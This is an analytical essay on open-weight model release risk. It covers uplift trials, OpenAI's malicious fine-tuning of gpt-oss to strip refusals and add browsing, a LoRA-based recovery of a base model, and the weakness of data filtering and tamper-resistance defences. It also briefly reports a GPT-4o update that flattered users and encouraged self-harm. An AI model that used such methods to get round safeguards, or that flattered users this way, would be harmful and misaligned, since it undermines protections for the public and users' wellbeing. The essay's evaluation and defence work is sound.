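Novices do get further with a usable model on many written tests. On a molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used, models alone scored 49%, novices using models scored 25%, and experts with only the internet scored 33%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 61% and novices using them scored 42%. A novice could apparently have done better by copying a good model's answer than by working on the question with its help.

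About 83% of participants made some attempt to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is to be expected when a person working alone gets 5% right and the model gets nearly half right, because most of the person's corrections will be wrong.

Deferring to a model works only as long as the model is more reliable than the person. The models Active Site's participants used often gave bad advice about the DNA task, and participants who accepted it could lose days of work. Deferring to a raw model would be riskier, because the model might be continuing a document in which the next answer is supposed to be wrong.

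There were exceptions. On one test about disease-causing organisms, novices with models scored 41%, about the same as the average model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of very hard questions, they scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers take this as a sign that people can add something on more open-ended questions. But a few participants found the test's full questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so the result is weak evidence that the novices contributed much themselves.

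When a model does better alone than with a person's help, it makes sense to leave the person out. With a scaffold, a model can complete many computer-based tasks with little help, though physical lab work still requires a person. The user's skill at prompting then matters less, so human trials may understate what a novice could achieve with a well-built agent. METR's author adds that outside developers can take months to build the tools that make a new model more useful, and a trial that begins soon after a release will miss them.

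Computer-based tests would also be the cheapest way to test a raw model with novices. The ten non-scientists in the Scale AI and SecureBio study already switched between two conditions, so researchers could add a third with a raw model and a fourth with the same model plus a ready-made prompt such as URIAL. The questions need not be about anything dangerous. The gap between the raw and chat conditions would measure how far difficulty of use holds novices back, and the fourth condition would show how much a prompt written by someone else reduces that difficulty.

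## Which version of a model should be tested before its weights are released?

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should test what a capable attacker could turn them into, because someone may do so soon after release. Developers have usually tested only the chat model they ship. OpenAI went further in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It trained a private copy to be as dangerous as possible, and released the ordinary version after concluding that the dangerous copy was below its threshold for severe risk.

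The thing that a developer tests at release, or that a rule applies to, is called the release artifact. An open-weight model offers at least four candidates:

- The raw weights, before any instruction tuning or safety training.
- The chat model as shipped, which refuses many harmful requests.
- The chat model without its refusals.
- The weights plus whatever an attacker could add, such as further training, a web browser or a scaffold.

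Testing the shipped product makes more sense for a closed model, because its customers mostly can't access any other version. But people who download a chat model's weights can remove the refusals and add tools.

### One biology test, four versions

One of OpenAI's tests, a set of long written questions about biological threats, shows how much the choice matters. Software grades the answers against experts' marking guides. Human experts score roughly 20%. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, scored zero as shipped because it refused to answer.

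| Version | Result on the test | Impression it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | None published; perhaps near zero on bare questions | Safe |
| Chat model as shipped | 0% | Safe |
| Chat model without refusals | Substantive answers in every part of the test | Riskier |
| The same, with biology training and a web browser | Above the human experts | Riskiest |

The entry for the raw weights is a guess, based on how often raw models fail to answer a bare question. Like the shipped model's score of zero, such a score would not measure the model's knowledge. FAR.AI's Safety Gap Toolkit found a similar gap between shipped and altered models at nearly every size it tested.

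### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted that the developers of recent open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by counting refusals of unsafe requests. A determined attacker would fine-tune the model first, so Wallace and colleagues did the same and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

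OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to what the company calls High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the model would give attackers much more than existing open models did. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also tracks the danger of AI that improves itself, but the researchers didn't fine-tune for it because gpt-oss was not close to High capability in that area and extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

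The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI trained a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b with the same reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology version practised on specialist questions, including some about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and learned to search the web as it reasoned. The cybersecurity version practised at a computer terminal on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden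 piece of text. It could also browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that publish solutions. They kept the hardest, professional-level challenges for the final test. OpenAI has not released either version.

### What the training achieved

In biology, the main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three internal tests. It fell short of the experts on two tests of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the median expert's score on one as 42% and OpenAI's warning level on the other as 36.4%. No model that OpenAI tested reached either figure.

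SecureBio helped run four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Two newer Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still working. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model on the internal tests, but another open model came close on most of them.

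Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model finished three points behind o3 and was not clearly better than the original gpt-oss. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model also had a browser, but 74% of the time it didn't try to use it, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on good ideas too early, and had little to do with knowledge of hacking.

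Wallace and colleagues also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. Nothing added more than four points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would be feasible for an attacker looking for flaws in open-source software on a private computer, but probably not for an intruder trying to stay hidden in a live network.

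Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, the cheapest parts of the attack, so a developer with a small budget could have found out much of what OpenAI did. This may not be true of other models. Wallace and colleagues expected only modest gains from more training because gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. An attacker could gain much more by training a model published raw or after light tuning, and testing such a model properly would take more of the expensive training.

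### From test results to a release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either subject, even after fine-tuning with some of the industry's best training software. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights, which OpenAI did on 5 August 2025.

Outside experts also reviewed the method. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers labelled most urgent. It added training data on troubleshooting and built a new test from unpublished laboratory procedures. It declined to use stronger scaffolds in every test because it expected little benefit. It also clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources, but left estimates of their costs for later.

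This is a better basis for a decision than a count of refusals, but OpenAI was still judging its own model against its own threshold. The threshold also concerns how much novices gain from the model, while the tests measured how well the model answered questions. The human trials showed that the two can differ a great deal.

### What the test could have missed

The ability that matters here can be written as a maximum. If W is the published weights and B is the attacker's budget, it is

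C(W, B) = max { score(m(W)) : cost(m) ≤ B }

where m is any modification, such as extra training, a tool, a scaffold or a combination of them. Nobody can try every m. OpenAI tried a handful at one very large budget, so its result is a lower limit on what that budget could achieve.

Wallace and colleagues list several changes that might have improved their results. Their training sets were small and left out some important skills. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had improved results with ones that track progress and pass subtasks to other agents. Further pretraining, which they did not do, might have restored some of the hazardous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

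A result like this also goes out of date. C rises for the same weights and budget as training gets cheaper and people invent better scaffolds and tools, which can help as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's limit is 60 points, the worst-case version of its model scores 50 at release, and better tools add one point a month. The model reaches the limit after ten months with no change to the original weights. Any developer can repeat the test, but only the developer of a closed model can then restrict access, because copies of open weights can't be recalled.

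A release therefore needs a margin of safety large enough to last until a better open model appears, since attackers will have less reason to improve the old one after that. Choosing the size of the margin takes some forecasting, and OpenAI did not publish such a forecast for gpt-oss.

### Does it help to withhold the raw version?

OpenAI published gpt-oss only as chat models that reason before they answer. Less than two weeks later, VentureBeat (2025) reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, had released gpt-oss-20b-base, a version of the smaller model. Morris reasoned that most of the pretrained model's knowledge was still in the weights and that a small change might bring back its old behaviour, so he trained a LoRA add-on for four days on ordinary web text.

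The altered model stopped working through problems step by step and went back to continuing text. It would also write content that OpenAI's version refuses to produce, including instructions for illegal activities. When Morris tested it on excerpts from six books, it reproduced passages from three word for word.

Critics objected that Morris could not have recovered the true base model. He replied that he had never claimed to have its weights, only to have "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", meaning that his model gives the next token roughly the same probabilities as the original would. Even this weaker claim is hard to check without OpenAI's base model. Some of the tuning clearly survived, because the model sometimes behaved like a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation. It could also still reason in OpenAI's chat format, though less well. Researchers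 who want to know what pretraining alone produces should be cautious about using it as a substitute for the original.

The dispute matters much less for misuse. An attacker wants useful answers, which are harder to get from a model that behaves like a raw one. Morris's method removes refusals along with much of what makes a chat model convenient, while other methods remove only the refusals. Withholding the raw version is therefore unlikely to give much protection if the developer publishes the chat model, which keeps most of the raw model's knowledge.

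Some developers publish raw versions of their models, such as Arcee AI's Trinity-Large-TrueBase and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B-Base, both from 2026. These developers should attack the raw version as well as any chat version, because the raw version may have fewer refusals to remove, and raw models given hundreds of attempts can sometimes solve more problems than their tuned versions. The tester should at least include worked examples in the prompt rather than ask bare questions, and preferably fine-tune the model first.

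### Compared with what?

Some researchers object that a high score in a worst-case test says little about whether a release makes the world more dangerous. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the right measure is marginal risk, with closed models, web search and other existing technology as the baseline. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

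1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. One of the seven was the hackathon by Gopal and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the kind of information its participants sought is also on the internet, and that finding it may not be the main obstacle to an attack.

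Another objection to worst-case tests is that hardly anyone who wants to cause mass harm has a computing budget in the millions, training software as good as OpenAI's and specialists to prepare the data. States may have all of these, but they also have other ways to get what they want. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling some of their data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Active Site's trial suggests that even a model that beats experts on written questions may not enable a novice to do the practical work.

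Wrongly withholding a model also does harm. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models let outside researchers study and reproduce results, let hospitals and banks keep sensitive data on their own computers, and stop a few companies from deciding what everyone's AI may do. If regulators required a test as expensive as OpenAI's, small developers might have to stop publishing weights, while the largest companies could easily afford it.

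These are good reasons not to treat a worst-case score as a forecast of harm, but weaker reasons to test only the shipped version. Removing refusals and attaching a browser accounted for most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, and hobbyists can do both. Not every attacker needs the skill or the money, because one person who has them can publish the modified model. A developer could answer much of the objection by reporting results at several budgets, such as nothing, a few hundred dollars and several million, so that readers could decide which attackers they find plausible.

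Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples, one of which shows that ease of use can itself be the marginal risk. People could make fake sexual images of others with Photoshop long before open image models existed, but a published model fine-tuned for the purpose is much easier for a non-expert to use. The researchers judged the added risk considerable. They judged it low in the other example, automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders already had tools for this.

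That second judgement dates from February 2024 and depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026, an open-weight model could write working attacks on known browser flaws, so someone should redo the assessment.

### A baseline that moves

In the notation used above, the marginal ability that a release adds is

C(W, B) − max C(W′, B)

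where the maximum runs over every model W′ that attackers can already get. For a fair comparison, the developer has to attack the existing models as hard as its own. OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune its rivals' models. It used jailbreak prompts where they refused, and in most tests gave them no browser. This probably made them look weaker than they could be, so the comparison with open models is more likely to overstate what gpt-oss added than to understate it.

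The comparison with o3 may err in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the real one or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. This treats o3's protections as worthless, so if they stop some attackers, gpt-oss adds more than the scores suggest. Kapoor and colleagues are right that nobody should assume a closed model's protections work, but it is also wrong to assume they always fail.

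Marginal risk can also stay small while absolute risk grows. If each new open model scores two points above the best existing one, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet after ten releases the best open model available to attackers scores 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk too. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

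The baseline has changed a lot since gpt-oss came out. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently added stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. The same update put the best open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones. If that gap has held, open-weight models have since reached roughly the level at which those companies added the protections. Many of those protections, such as monitoring users, do not work on a downloaded model.

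### Available to everyone, usable by some

A worst-case test measures what someone could do with the weights, but not how many people could do it. That number depends on access, which Solaiman and colleagues distinguish from availability. Two equally available models can differ greatly in access. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight H100 chips, whereas the weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on one, and gpt-oss-20b can run with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

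OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger gpt-oss model. That was reasonable for estimating the worst case, since the smaller model is less capable. It is less helpful for estimating how many people might misuse gpt-oss, because far more people can run the smaller model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, although models may also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run. A new model that scores slightly lower than an existing one could still add risk if it runs on a laptop and the existing one needs a rack of servers.

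A model can be available without being accessible, because many people who can download it can't do much with it. This gives some support to those who think worst-case tests are alarmist. But access can increase after release without any action by the developer, as other people build interfaces, write tutorials, compress the weights and rent out hosted copies. Solaiman and colleagues point out that malicious users have the same access to open tools as everyone else. A developer that relies on a model being hard to run is therefore relying on other people not to make it easier.

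A useful safety report would estimate, for each version tested, how many people could make it and how many could use it once somebody else had made it. For a version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed, the second number is probably much larger than the first.

### What the rules require

Companies mostly decide for themselves how hard to try when they test a model. At least 12 had published safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year before, according to the *International AI Safety Report* update. These frameworks describe the tests a company intends to run. OpenAI says that testing an open-weight model should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. Most of the disagreement over worst-case tests is about what range is reasonable and which modifications are feasible. By mid-2026, developers still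 rarely tested models with malicious fine-tuning before release, and researchers had not agreed on a rigorous way to estimate the worst case.

In the United States, the closest thing to official advice is a draft. The second public version of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) came out in January 2025, and NIST, the standards agency that the institute belonged to, took comments until March. This version extended the guidance beyond developers to other organisations in the AI supply chain, which is relevant to open weights because hosts and redistributors affect who can use them. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still describes the guide as a draft.

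The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has more specific requirements. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's section on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Developers that sign the code must use methods at least as good as the state of the art, and must minimise the risk that a test misses an ability or that the model deceives the testers. Their methods must also match what likely misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and more computing time per question.

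To match likely misusers, the developer of an open-weight model would probably have to remove the refusals, since many people already do that to other models. The code is less clear about expensive attacks. A developer could argue that nobody likely to misuse its model has millions of dollars to spend on training, and the list of methods is only a set of examples. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss probably went beyond what the wording on misusers requires.

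The requirements also apply to few developers. The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety rules, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If every chip had run at its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would have been

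2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

Real training runs are slower than that, so gpt-oss-120b was probably below the threshold. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect three days before OpenAI released it. The Commission could begin enforcing them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

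## Can misuse be made difficult on purpose?

Developers can make some kinds of misuse harder on purpose. But once a model's weights are public, an attacker with the right data and skill can remove the obstacles built so far with fairly modest resources. Of these obstacles, leaving dangerous material out of pretraining works best. Keeping the weights private gives much firmer control, but only until someone else releases an equally capable open model.

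The difficulty of using a raw model hinders a chemistry teacher as much as a poisoner, and it shrinks every time someone publishes a better prompt or tool. A safeguard aimed at a particular harm should hinder the teacher little or not at all, and it should keep working as tools improve.

Researchers test such a safeguard by attacking it. They fine-tune the protected model on text about the restricted subject and measure how much training it needs to match an unprotected model. The more training it needs, the greater its tamper resistance. Researchers usually count training in steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text, but some count tokens, computing or money instead. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any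 safeguard. A developer can therefore at most make undoing it too much trouble.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Ordinary safety training is fragile because it leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. If a model never learned a subject, neither removing its refusals nor prompting it cleverly will bring out knowledge of that subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* with raw models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The researchers came mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They trained one model on the full collection of text. For the others, software first searched every document for technical terms connected with biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern.

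The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. In the milder version, a small language model checked the documents flagged in the last stage of pretraining and cleared nearly half of them, so the word list alone throws out a lot of ordinary science. Either way, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology. A model can get 46% right just by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the models never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

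O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those other defences.

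The filtered models did well, however, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could therefore look up what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would probably add little. But the model might still help by explaining a difficult paper to someone who could find it but not understand it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own subject better than novices do. They add that the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

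Filtering also works better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. Spam and propaganda require hardly any specialist knowledge, so filtering has little to remove. In cybersecurity, the knowledge needed to attack a system largely overlaps with the knowledge needed to defend it. Results also depend on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective.

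### What 10,000 steps cost

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run 10,000.

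Counting steps therefore measures the cheapest part of the job. The full cost is

cost of restoring an ability = computing + data + skilled labour

O'Brien and colleagues think data may become the main obstacle. The harmless biology texts they used, related datasets and test questions together cost their makers over $200,000. They guess that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to get. If the data cost $20,000, the $50 of computing would be about 0.25% of the total. But nobody has measured how good the data would need to be.

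One person could do this work for everyone by publishing the restored model, just as one person can publish a model without refusals. Fewer people may volunteer, though, because many who remove refusals want fiction or role-play and don't mind a gap in a model's knowledge of virology.

Maiwald and colleagues studied data filtering in models that predict the properties of proteins instead of predicting text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected other tasks. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 of computing, even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights. The researchers already had the removed data, so this figure excludes the cost of obtaining it, which may be an attacker's largest expense.

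Filtering seems to work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to a 30-fold cut in computing. Both effects grew with model size.

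A large gap in a model's knowledge can still be easy to close with fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make this harder by combining filtering with training that, at regular intervals during pretraining, pushed the model to get worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been filtered. Their smallest model needed only three times as much.

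The absolute amounts were small. The largest model caught up after about 2.1 million tokens, compared with 0.1 million for filtering alone. Pretraining had used roughly 20 tokens per weight, or about 20 billion, so the attacker's share of the work was

2.1 million / 20 billion ≈ 0.01%

These numbers are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers. That ability may recover sooner than the ability to answer difficult questions, because a model can improve its predictions just by learning the papers' style.

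### Training weights to resist change

Repeating a large model's pretraining is very expensive, so many researchers have looked for defences that a developer can add to a finished model. One type simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests afterwards. Another is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability.

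*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) both found defences against fine-tuning vulnerable to simple attacks. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that their own defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

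### Controlling who gets what

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can undo a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outside testing found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because users had downloaded their own copies. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads of it a month.

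Hosting lets a company watch for misuse, close accounts and repair faults, while customers can still use the model and sometimes fine-tune it. But customers must send their data to the host and accept its prices and rules. They cannot examine the weights, and the model they rely on may become unavailable. Some harmful requests will also get past the host's safeguards.

Developers can vet users and give a risky ability to those with a good reason to have it, such as people who repair critical software. Training a separate model for each group would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Removing a module left a model much like one never trained on the subject. A developer could keep the complete version for vetted users and offer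 everyone else one without the module. The researchers tested this on models of up to 5 billion weights.

Vetting users requires someone to decide who qualifies, and a large company or university can prove its good intentions more easily than an independent researcher can. Vetting also works poorly when approved users receive the model's weights, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked.

A developer can also delay publishing the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes that developers move through stages such as monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, and widen access only when the evidence supports it. This keeps most of the benefits of an open model and lets the developer find problems while it can still fix them. But researchers and small firms have to work with older models while they wait.

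Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI developer, tested its open-weight model Inkling before release, including by fine-tuning it to estimate the worst case. The lab also considered whether Inkling's accessibility and ease of customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. OpenAI had also considered ease of use in its decision about GPT-2.

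### Who bears the cost?

The main objection to adding difficulty is that it burdens law-abiding people first. They respect licences, fill in application forms and wait for approval, while someone planning a crime can download a model that someone else has already modified.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models support outside research, protect privacy and help keep a few companies from controlling AI. The release of DeepSeek-R1, for example, let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that researchers and businesses also like being able to retrain and combine open models, and usually pay less for them.

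Raw models have uses of their own. Researchers need them to find out what pretraining alone teaches a model. People building an assistant for a language with few speakers can start from a raw model without having to undo another company's choices about how an assistant should talk. Firms that can't afford to pretrain a model can still afford to tune one. Stanford could make Alpaca cheaply only because Meta had already paid to pretrain LLaMA.

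Filtering also has drawbacks for legitimate users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists classification errors, cultural bias and the many languages of the internet among the difficulties, and notes that whether a text is harmful can depend on context. A filter built mainly for English could easily discard harmless text in a smaller language, where less text is available.

Restricting one subject also makes a model worse at related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine harmed performance on biology questions about a third as much as on medical ones. With their added measure, the ratio fell to about a seventh, although the absolute harm to biology was slightly greater. The loss would be noticeable to a biology student but probably not to a novelist.

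This objection is strongest against measures that make a model harder for everyone to use. A developer that withholds instruction tuning to prevent misuse makes the model worse for every user, and one skilled person can undo the protection. Filtering a narrow set of material out of the training data affects ordinary users less and is harder for an attacker to overcome. But it protects only the model trained on the filtered data, and an attacker can choose an equally capable open model trained on unfiltered text.

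### What a delay can buy

A temporary obstacle can still be worth having if people use the delay to prepare. Software flaws are the clearest example. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. If defenders get such a model first, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers get one.

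Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After ten months, 11% are left. After seven months it is 21%, and after four months 41%. The benefit of holding a model back therefore depends heavily on how soon an open model catches up. If a developer waits D months and somebody else releases an equally capable open model after L months, then

useful delay = min(D, L)

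Waiting longer than the lag L gains nothing. AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the institute's warning that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

The lag varies by model and subject. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint British and American government tests of a newer Chinese open-weight model. The model did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cybersecurity tasks but was still far behind the leading American models.

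No single developer controls L, and perhaps no single country does. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so American companies would gain little time even if they all held back. China might become more restrictive. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

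The argument for delay also assumes that defenders get access early and act on it. Bengio and colleagues made society's resilience to misuse a separate research priority in 2026, because nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public. Their suggestions include faster software repairs and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. A delay of a few months may be enough to fix a browser, but not to develop and stockpile a new antiviral drug.
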